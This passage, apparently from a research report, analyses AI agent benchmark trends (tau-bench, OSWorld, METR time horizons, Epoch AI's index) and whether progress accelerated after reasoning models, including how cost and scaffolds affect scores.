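Other faults lower scores, including mistakes by the simulated customer. For *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), pairs of annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. The errors made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones.

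Sierra has since repaired many tasks. Barres and colleagues used checked versions of the retail and airline tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the latest release includes more than 75 further fixes to them. According to Future AGI, which sells tools for testing agents, the original repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date.

Repairs on this scale can account for most of the apparent progress in 2025. GPT-4.1 scored at most 36% on the original airline tasks in the Princeton tests, and 56% on the repaired ones in the tests by Barres and colleagues. Some of that 20-point difference comes from changes in the simulated customer and the scaffold. Still, it is larger than the 13-point rise in the record from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 57% to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70%. The retail and airline scores from August 2025 onwards should not count as a continuation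 of the earlier series.

### Telecom: when the customer also has to act

In tau-bench, the customer only talks. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which a customer with a dead connection also has to do things, such as restarting the phone or turning off airplane mode, while the agent talks them through it. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. The simulated customer has 30 for a simulated phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it.

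Software generates the tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that causes it (for example, by switching on airplane mode), one or more tool calls that fix it, and a test that checks whether it is fixed. Barres and colleagues defined 15 groups of alternative faults and combined them into 2,285 tasks, of which they chose 114 for the benchmark. An agent passes if the phone works at the end, regardless of the steps the agent took.

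Barres and colleagues also tested agents without a customer to find out what made the tasks hard. The agent received a written description of the problem and operated the phone itself. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower with a customer than without one, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Even a model that could diagnose the fault often failed to guide someone else through the repair. In the normal setting, with a customer, success also fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

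When Tau2 Telecom launched in June 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 34%, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. In August, OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 2.6-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is only about three tasks.

### Why did telecom rise so much faster than airline?

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out four months apart, and both have scores on all three domains of tau²-bench.

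| Domain | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 34% | 96.7% | 63 | 4.0 |
| Retail | 74% | 81% | 7 | 0.4 |
| Airline | 56% | 63% | 7 | 0.3 |

One explanation is that faults in the older domains hold scores down. An OpenAI employee who posts as tedsanders used this argument to defend the company's emphasis on telecom. Retail and airline tasks compare the agent's work with one reference solution, so an agent that finds another valid solution gets no credit, whereas telecom tasks only test whether the problem is fixed. The simulated customer is also more reliable in telecom because it can look up the state of the phone instead of making it up. It made a task impossible in 6% of telecom conversations.

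He has a stake in the matter, but his point about grading is sound. It explains only a small part of the difference, though. If customer errors capped airline scores at 87%, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.1, measured against that ceiling, would be about 0.4 log-odds units instead of 0.3. Even a ceiling of 70% would raise the gain only to 0.8, a fifth of the gain on telecom.

The uniformity of the telecom tasks probably matters more. They all combine the same few faults, and the policy includes steps for diagnosing them. A model that learns to follow these steps and check each one with the customer can pass nearly every task, while one that makes occasional mistakes will fail most of the longer ones. Small differences in reliability therefore produce large differences in score (high discrimination, in item response theory). The airline's rules vary with membership level, ticket class and payment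 method, so learning to handle one case helps less with others.

Practice on similar tasks could have the same effect. Alibaba and DeepSeek both build many simulated tool environments for reinforcement learning, and a troubleshooting procedure with an automatic check is easy to reproduce in one. The code that generates telecom tasks is also public. None of this shows that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on such tasks, but they suit this kind of training better than airline disputes do.

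Telecom scores can also depend heavily on which model plays the simulated customer. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom* lists HyperCLOVA X 32B Think at 65.1% when GPT-4.1 plays the customer and 92.3% when GPT-5.1 does. GPT-5.1 as the agent scored about 81% with either customer. The size of the effect therefore varies by agent, which makes it hard to correct for. *MAD-OPD* used another customer, Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed 300 steps.

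These explanations make telecom weak evidence about the general pace of progress. Agents did learn to guide a customer through a technical repair within a few months. But the rate, roughly 7.6 log-odds units a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, depends heavily on how the test's designers built the tasks, and there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

### Current scores and newer tests

Telecom no longer separates good models from each other. In the tests that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ran itself, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 share the top score of 99.1%. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small and cheap model, follows at 98.8%.

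The highest score OpenRouter lists on the repaired airline tasks is 80.0%, by GPT-5.1. OpenRouter runs the test to compare the companies that host each model, not to rank the models, so newer models may well do better. Steel.dev lists overall averages of 70.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 69.9% for GPT-5.2, and attributes both to a Sierra test with its own settings for the simulated customer and the judge. The earliest scores in the series used a different simulated customer and no judge, so these averages cannot extend it.

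Harder tests have replaced the earlier ones, but they came too late to show how fast agents improved before reasoning models. The third generation of tau-bench includes a banking domain in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large, unorganised collection of documents before it uses any tools. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of AutomationBench, which simulates a company's business software and scores the share of a task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a safety rule. Unlike tau-bench, it gives partial credit, so an agent's scores on the two are not comparable. Toolathlon and MCP Atlas, which test agents on larger collections of software tools, date from 2025.

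### Function-calling leaderboards

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard started in early 2024, early enough to span both break dates. At first, it tested whether a model could turn a request into a correct function call, for instance by choosing a weather function and filling in the right city. Yao and colleagues point out that such tests put everything the model needs into the first message, so the model never has to ask a question or deal with a refusal.

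The leaderboard's maintainers have since changed what it measures. The third version, from September 2024, added multi-turn conversations in which each tool call changes the state of a simulated system. The fourth, from 2025, added agentic tasks such as searching the web and managing memory. These tasks make up 40% of the overall score, and multi-turn conversations make up another 30%.

Overall scores from different versions therefore cannot form one series. A model that gets 90% of single calls right, 50% of the longer conversations and 30% of the agentic tasks would score 90% on a test made up of single calls, but 54% with the fourth version's weights (0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 30). The third version appeared in the same month as o1-preview, so a chart that joined the versions would show a drop just when an acceleration might begin. Comparing scores on a single unchanged category would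 be fairer, but good models already found single calls easy in 2024, which left little room for faster improvement.

### Did agents become more consistent?

An agent's average success can rise while it remains too erratic to trust. On the airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the "think" tool succeeded in 33.2% of attempts, but its pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task, was only 10.0%. With the tool and the tuned prompt, Anthropic reports an average of 58.4% and a pass^5 of 34.0%. Consistency improved proportionally more than average success, without any further training of the model. Barres and colleagues found that scores fell faster with increasing k on telecom tasks than on airline tasks, so the telecom averages reported at model launches are a weaker guide to consistency.

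However, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) found that rising capability had brought only small improvements in reliability across 14 models released over about 18 months. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used tau-bench and GAIA to test whether agents behave the same way on repeated attempts, cope with small changes to the task or faults in their tools, predict when they are likely to be wrong, and avoid serious harm when they fail.

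*Benchmark*, the project's results page for a cleaned set of airline tasks, lists a top average success rate of 83.1%. The same agent scores 0.77 out of 1 for reaching the same outcome each time it repeats a task. It would therefore handle some identical requests correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another, which a chart of average scores would not show.

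## Does the acceleration hold across benchmarks?

Of the four main agent benchmarks, only tau-bench shows clearly faster progress after September 2024 in both percentage points and log-odds. OSWorld shows it clearly only in percentage points, WebArena doesn't show it, and BrowseComp has no earlier trend to compare with. Broader measures of AI capability do show an acceleration, but they lean towards programming and mathematics.

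The table uses 12 September 2024 as the break date, except for OSWorld, where it uses October 2024 because only one set of scores is older than that. On Online-Mind2Web, the later rate starts from Operator in January 2025, so it leaves out the sudden rise just before it.

| Benchmark | Length of earlier record | Points per year, before and after | Log-odds per year, before and after | Faster afterwards? |
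|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | None | – and 25 | – and 1.5 | Too little data |
| WebArena (copied websites), without Jace.AI | 14 months | 20 and 23 | 1.1 and 1.0 | No clear change |
| WebArena, with Jace.AI | 14 months | 37 and 11 | 1.8 and 0.5 | Slower |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 5 months | About 0 and at most 26 | About 0 and at most 1.2 | A jump, then too little data |
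| OSWorld (desktops) | 6 months | 19 and 42 | 1.4 and 1.8 | No clear change |
| tau-bench, retail | 15 months | 5 and 23 | 0.2 and 1.3 | Faster |
| tau-bench, airline | 15 months | 2 and 33 | 0.1 and 1.4 | Faster |

WebArena and tau-bench have the longest records from before reasoning models, but their results differ on whether progress accelerated. Scaffolds are the most likely reason. Developers spent 2023 and 2024 building scaffolds specifically for WebArena's few sites, which raised the top score quickly before reasoning models existed. The early tau-bench scores come from general models with ordinary function calling, so the top score there rose mainly when a better model came out.

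Even the tau-bench result is weaker than it looks in the table. At least some of the later scores come from a version of the benchmark with repaired tasks, and moving the break to January 2025 can remove most or all of the speed-up.

The benchmarks more consistently show a burst of progress around the turn of 2025. Between September 2024 and February 2025, the top retail score on tau-bench rose from 63% to 81%. On live websites, the best agents' scores rose from about 30% to about 60% between October and February. On OSWorld with 15 steps, the best screenshot agent scored 6% in April 2024 and 27% in February 2025. These three gains are not fully independent evidence, because the same two models, OpenAI's computer-using agent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the high scores on both live websites and OSWorld, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also set the tau-bench record.

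### An index that sped up before reasoning models

Epoch AI's composite index covers more models and a longer period than any agent benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A 20-point gain like that would take about two and a half years at the earlier rate and about 16 months at the later one.

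The earlier rate is less certain than the later one. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with estimates from before 2023. Progress before the break was also very uneven, as these selected records from Epoch AI's list of scores show.

| Date | Model | Index score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | No |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | No |
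| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | No |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Yes |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | Yes |

The record score barely changed in the 13 months after GPT-4. Progress was fastest later in 2024, when the record rose by 15 points in just over eight months, a rate of about 22 points a year. From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, it rose by about 13 points a year, which is still well above 8.

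The estimated break is in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, when nobody could use a reasoning model yet. That timing doesn't necessarily rule out reasoning models as the cause of the initial speed-up, because the actual break may have come later. The estimate comes from fitting two lines that have to meet, and with that method a jump in scores makes the break appear earlier.

Suppose the true change happened at time $T$, with a jump of $J$ points and an increase of $g$ points a year in the rate of progress. The line through the later scores, extended backwards, meets the line through the earlier ones when $J + g(t-T) = 0$, which gives

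$$t = T - \frac{J}{g}$$

With rates of 8 and 15 points a year, $g$ is 7, so a jump of 2.9 points when o1-preview came out would be enough to make the lines meet five months too early. OpenAI released o1-mini the same day, and it scored 4.1 points above the previous record. Reasoning models could therefore have caused the whole acceleration even if the lines meet in April.

Scores from the spring of 2024 are a reason to doubt that reasoning models caused all of the acceleration. The record rose by 5 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May, and neither model reasons at length. Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash also rose from 122.5 in its May version to 130.0 in its September version. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 125 to 134, includes GPT-4 Turbo's score. Still, it is most likely that non-reasoning models had started to improve faster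 by the middle of 2024 and that reasoning models then added a jump.

For comparison, Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released. Neither date is precise enough for the six-month difference to mean much.

### Which curve predicts later scores best?

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted scores they had not yet been fitted to. One was a single straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line whose slope could change at one date if the data justified it. The other five steepened smoothly, ranging from one that grew only slightly faster than a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

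Epoch AI applied all eight to four measures of capability.

| Measure | What it covers | First scores to predict came after | Sped up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a log scale | Software and research tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No |

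Each test started with the scores up to the date in the third column and then added one score at a time. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, but it also measured errors for the next score alone and for periods of three, nine and twelve months.

Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on four differently prepared versions of the data, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One version used only record-setting models. Another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, which reduces the effect of a single lucky score. The other two used daily values.

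On the first three measures, the separate lines predicted best. There was a jump between them, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several of the smoothly steepening curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI says it therefore cannot determine a precise rate.

That leaves the cause open as well. Separate lines are consistent with reasoning models having changed the rate of progress, while a smooth curve is consistent with progress already speeding up gradually when they arrived. For both the composite index and the time horizon, the test began before o1-preview, so its early rounds had no reasoning models to fit a second line to and couldn't help decide between the two explanations.

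WeirdML V2 is the exception, since a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models in this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't speed up there because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Alternatively, the index may have too few early scores to reveal a break. If the restrictions are the reason, agent benchmarks should be more favourable to new models, since agents can use tools and take many steps.

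Epoch AI's main caveat, that its three positive results lean towards programming and mathematics, still applies. AI companies have deliberately worked on both fields, and a computer can easily check the answers.

Automatic checking can't fully explain why progress accelerated on some benchmarks and not others, because WebArena and tau-bench both use programs to check results and only tau-bench shows an acceleration. The difference probably also depends on which tasks developers chose to train their models on and how much scaffolds had already raised scores.

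### Software tasks

Unlike most of the scores behind a general index, METR's time horizon measures agents, but its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double.

| Models released | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
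|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grew faster in recent years on both sets of tasks. The rows overlap, so the difference between them understates how much the rate changed. Most of the models in the last row came out after the first reasoning models, but the table doesn't show when the change happened.

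METR's estimates for individual models show the timing more clearly. On the newer tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Period | From and to | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | About two years |
| May 2024 to February 2025 | GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 80 days |
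| February to November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | About 113 days |

The horizon grew very slowly, then very quickly, and then somewhat less quickly, though still much faster than at first. This resembles the burst on the agent benchmarks and on Epoch AI's index. Each period is based on only two models, and the intervals are wide (e.g. 3 to 10 minutes for GPT-4o), so the difference between 80 and 113 days could easily be noise. The slow first period is harder to dismiss as noise, but any comparison with 2023 makes later progress look fast, because GPT-4 was so advanced for its time that no other model improved on it much for more than a year.

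The newer tasks also made measured progress faster, though METR used a slightly different set of models with them. Among models tested on both sets of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only 5 of those 31 have measured rather than estimated human times.

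In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, a penalty on steep slopes that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The penalty had raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is only about four weeks of progress at 89 days per doubling. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, the doubling time for the last period would rise from 113 days to about 130.

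METR also tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Different success curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Excluding public tasks lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to a little over 7, mostly because it had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. METR found no signs that the model had memorised them, so the drop was probably large because an estimate at this level depends on so few tasks.

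Errors in the human times may also inflate the longest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be somewhat overestimated, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

All these changes mostly lower recent horizons and so make progress look slower, but they're too small to remove the acceleration. From the start of 2024 to November 2025, a doubling time of 89 days gives nearly eight doublings, compared with three and a half at the long-run rate. Even a 40% cut to recent horizons removes less than one doubling. In a post for METR (2026), however, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

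The time horizon is less useful for measuring progress during 2026 because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It added this warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated list of results, in May, when it included an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Did computer use keep pace with software?

METR's July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks is the most direct test of whether the trend in software extends to agent tasks on websites and desktops. METR found that horizons on software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

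METR describes computer use as about two years behind software tasks. A 50-fold gap in time horizon is 5.6 doublings, which would take about 22 months at four months per doubling. A horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is 2 minutes, a little below GPT-4's horizon on software tasks at its release in March 2023.

METR suggests that poor tools may explain some of the gap. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. But inaccurate clicks may not explain the short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of locating buttons in a screenshot.

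The doubling time for OSWorld depends heavily on METR's assumed slope of 0.6, which means that each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success on a task. METR had to assume a slope because it had only overall scores.

OSWorld's official scores rose by about 1.7 log-odds units a year between October 2025 and August 2026. If all the tasks were about equally long, this would give the following doubling times for different slopes.

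| Slope | Doublings per year | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 (METR's assumption) | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 8.5 |

The same scores could thus mean that desktop agents were improving faster than software agents or much more slowly. METR saw this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test with results for easy, medium and hard problems. The true slope there is well above 0.6, so when METR assumed 0.6, high scores looked like much longer horizons and the horizon appeared to grow faster than it did. A wrong slope matters less for comparing earlier and later progress on one benchmark, because it distorts both rates in the same way as long as the true slope stays constant.

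Another problem was that the scores came from public leaderboards with different scaffolds, and some OSWorld entries used a small extra model to find the right place to click. The trend also covered only about a year, since OSWorld dates from April 2024. METR says it is highly uncertain about OSWorld and lists task-by-task results for OSWorld and WebArena first among the data it wants.

METR's comparison shows that agents improved on OSWorld and WebArena about as fast as on software at the time. This doesn't show that progress in computer use accelerated, because agents could have been improving at that rate all along. METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain it examined, but the rates varied a lot. The horizon doubled in about three months on mock mathematics competitions and in about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, measured by how long drivers could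 leave it in control.

OSWorld 2.0, whose median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, provides a rough update for desktop agents. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has listed completion rates of 31% and 44%. With a slope of 0.6, these correspond to horizons of about 40 and 75 minutes. Starting from 2 minutes in March 2025, the horizon would have doubled every three to four months. That is close to the rate for software, so desktop agents seem to remain about as far behind as before.

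This estimate is very uncertain because it combines two different benchmarks, treats every OSWorld 2.0 task as having the median length, and depends on the same assumed slope. OSWorld 2.0 also requires an agent to pass every checkpoint, which probably makes its tasks harder for their length than those in the original OSWorld.

### A second acceleration after October 2025?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a later change. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews with employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation and AI use.

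METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR estimates that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

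METR's baseline period starts a month before Epoch AI's estimated break, so it includes nearly all of the rapid progress that followed the first reasoning models. A doubling of that pace would be a second acceleration, probably with a different cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause it. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic using AI in its own research, but calls this guess very uncertain.

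The estimate varies a good deal with the models and methods used. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different versions of the analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

The commentator thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models rule out a single step up at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, though he accepts that the public models alone could fit one. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. But a jump and a faster rate look alike at first, and METR had only a year of scores since October 2025.

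Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further limits that METR acknowledges. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI, however, found that the best models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That is hard to reconcile with unusually slow progress after that date, though Anthropic's models could have improved at a different rate from the best models overall.

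Public results on desktop tasks don't show a second acceleration like the one in Anthropic's index after October 2025. On OSWorld, the best Claude models gained about 1.8 log-odds units a year between October 2024 and September 2025, and 1.7 in the official runs from October 2025 to August 2026. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, the rates become 1.9 and 2.1, still far from a doubling. These results cover only publicly available models, and including Anthropic's unreleased models could change the conclusion.

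## How much of the gain came from spending more computation?

Some of the rise in agent scores came from using more computation on each task. On BrowseComp, one open model's score rose from 19% to 54% when it did more searching and checking, with no change to its weights. But newer models have beaten older ones at the same price per token and under the same token limit. Nobody can yet say how much of the acceleration would remain at a fixed cost, because cost data from before September 2024 are missing.

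### Scores at different budgets

A record score depends on both the agent's ability and how much its developer spent on each attempt. Suppose the best agents of 2024 and 2025 scored as follows at three levels of spending per attempt.

| | $1 a task | $4 a task | $16 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 agent | 40% | 41% | 42% |
| 2025 agent | 45% | 53% | 60% |

For example, a developer might run its agent at $1 a task in 2024 and publish a score of 40%, then spend $16 a task in 2025 and publish 60%. The record would rise by 20 percentage points, even if the score at a fixed $1 a task rose by only 5.

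It would be natural to credit the other 15 points to spending, but the table also supports a different split. Giving the old agent $16 adds only 2 points, and replacing it with the new agent at that price adds 18. If $S(B)$ is an agent's score at budget $B$, both of these are correct:

$$S_{\text{new}}(16) - S_{\text{old}}(1) = \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(1) - S_{\text{old}}(1)}_{5} + \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(16) - S_{\text{new}}(1)}_{15}$$

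$$S_{\text{new}}(16) - S_{\text{old}}(1) = \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(16) - S_{\text{old}}(16)}_{18} + \underbrace{S_{\text{old}}(16) - S_{\text{old}}(1)}_{2}$$

The splits differ because the new agent gains more from a larger budget than the old one does. A full answer therefore needs scores for both agents at low and high budgets. Developers seldom publish more than one of these four scores, and they tend to publish the highest. OpenAI, for example, notes that the scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement are the maximum at any reasoning effort.

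### The cost-accuracy frontier

An agent is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other agent scores at least as well for less money. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Princeton University's *HAL* lists o3 at 9.2% for $111 and o4-mini, in a simpler scaffold, at 9.2% for $1.74. They tie on score, but o4-mini's lower cost means that o3 is not on the frontier and o4-mini may be.

A user can also mix agents. On tau-bench's airline tasks, DeepSeek V3 scored 44% for $5.43 and o4-mini scored 56% for $11.36. Choosing between them by coin toss for each task would give about 50% for $8.40 on average. Researchers therefore often draw the frontier as straight lines between the best agents.

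Before the first reasoning models came out, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* for comparing agents on cost as well as accuracy. They ran agents five times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and plotted accuracy against the cost of the model calls. Costs varied widely, mainly because of LATS, a method that searches through many possible solutions. They argued that a leaderboard without costs rewards developers for making unlimited calls to get tiny gains. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which followed their advice and logged the cost of every task, reports that Kapoor and colleagues also found simple changes that removed many calls with little loss of accuracy.

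### Reasoning and ordinary models at similar cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2025 paper covers 21,730 rollouts by nine models on nine benchmarks in web navigation, programming, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000 in total. The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 rollouts. The same software runs all the agents and records their model calls, but most benchmarks have their own scaffold, and only three of the nine share a general-purpose one.

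Expensive models were seldom worth their price. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier of cost and accuracy for one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, at less than 1% of the price per token. However, accuracy tended to rise with the number of tokens used on six of the nine benchmarks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also compared four models at lower and higher reasoning effort. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If extra reasoning had no effect, we would expect at least 18 such results by chance, so 21 doesn't show that it does harm. The "high" setting also allowed Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than laboratories use for record scores. The effect seems to depend on the task. With higher effort, o4-mini's best score rose from 36% to 56% on the airline tasks but fell from 58% to 56% on GAIA.

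OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 allow a nearly controlled comparison. Both came out in April 2025 and cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, but only o3 reasons at length. Their results in the table come from Princeton University's *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* and *o3 Medium (April 2025)*. The other pairs come from the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page and from *TAU-bench Airline*. Each cost is for a run of the whole benchmark.

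| Benchmark | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (slow web errands) | GPT-4.1: 17.4% for $14 | o3: 38.8% for $15 | +21 |
| GAIA, research scaffold | GPT-4.1: 50.3% for $110 | o3: 32.7% for $136 | −18 |
| GAIA, general-purpose scaffold | GPT-4.1: 49.7% for $74 | o4-mini, low effort: 58.2% for $73 | +8 |
| GAIA, cheap models | DeepSeek V3: 36.4% for $5.0 | DeepSeek R1: 30.3% for $5.5 | −6 |
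| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | GPT-4.1: 33.3% for $107 | o3: 24.4% for $120 | −9 |
| tau-bench, airline | GPT-4.1: 36% for $8.2 | o4-mini, low effort: 36% for $7.1 | 0 |

The reasoning model did better in two pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and the average difference is close to zero. These results show no general advantage for long reasoning at similar cost, but they are too limited to rule one out. All are single runs, and AssistantBench has only 33 tasks, according to Princeton University's *AssistantBench Leaderboard*, so even a 21-point gap there is about two standard errors.

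The 18-point loss on GAIA is too large to be due to chance, but it probably reflects a poor match between o3 and the scaffold. The smaller o4-mini scored 47.9% with the same scaffold. On Online-Mind2Web, o3 scored higher than GPT-4.1 with the SeeAct scaffold but lower with Browser Use.

The cost figures are also unreliable. The leaderboard uses prices from September 2025, after OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80%. At its launch price, o3's AssistantBench run would have cost about $76, five times as much as GPT-4.1's, so the first pair in the table would not count as similar in cost. The figures also exclude providers' discounts for text a model has already read, which matter a lot for agents that reread their history at every step.

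A more serious problem is that the software counted some model calls twice, according to an October 2026 notice on *Online Mind2Web*. The costs reported for that benchmark are exactly double the true cost for some models and correct for others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had reported that two agents on this benchmark scored within about two points of each other, although one cost nine times as much ($1,577 against $171). If the error affects only one of them, the true ratio is either under 5 or over 18. The notice covers only this benchmark, but the same software recorded the costs in the table, so some of those may also be wrong.

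All the models in the table date from December 2024 or later. GPT-4.1 is a non-reasoning model, but it came out after the first reasoning models, and OpenAI may have used what it learned from them to improve it. Comparing the pairs therefore cannot show whether progress sped up after reasoning models appeared.

### How far BrowseComp scores follow the budget

Extra computation raises scores more on BrowseComp than on most tests, because an agent that hasn't found the answer can keep looking. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on open models with fixed weights, using a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions and measuring computation in tool calls.

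Allowing the models to search more did little by itself, because they usually stopped early. Zeng and colleagues then had the software reject the first answer and prompt the model to try another approach. GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, more than doubled its searches, and its score rose from 19% to 27%. Alibaba's Qwen3-2507 rose from 8% to 18% over several rounds. Pushing the models further eventually lowered scores, apparently because they lost track during very long attempts.

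Parallel attempts raised the potential score much more. GLM-4.5 answered 16% of questions correctly on one attempt, while at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 67% of them. But a user doesn't know which attempt is correct, and choosing the most common answer gave a score of only 41%.

Using some of the computation to check answers was more efficient than using it all to search for them. GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to reach an answer and 18 to check one. Raising its score from 30% to 40% took about 500 more calls per question when all of them went to new attempts. It took about 100 more when a second copy of the model checked the existing answers and the software chose the one with the highest confidence rating.

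With these methods combined, GLM-4.5 reached 54%, slightly above the first record of 51.5%, set by OpenAI's deep research. Tongyi DeepResearch went from 43.4% to 69.0%. GLM-4.5 gained 1.6 log-odds units and Tongyi DeepResearch gained 1.1, while the BrowseComp record has risen by about 1.5 a year. More computation at test time therefore raised scores by roughly as much as a year of progress, at least for models that started with a modest amount of computation.

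The leading laboratories already use a lot of computation on single agents, so they gain less from adding more agents. Steel.dev lists scores for several models working alone and in teams.

| Model | Alone | As a team | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 0.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 0.6 |
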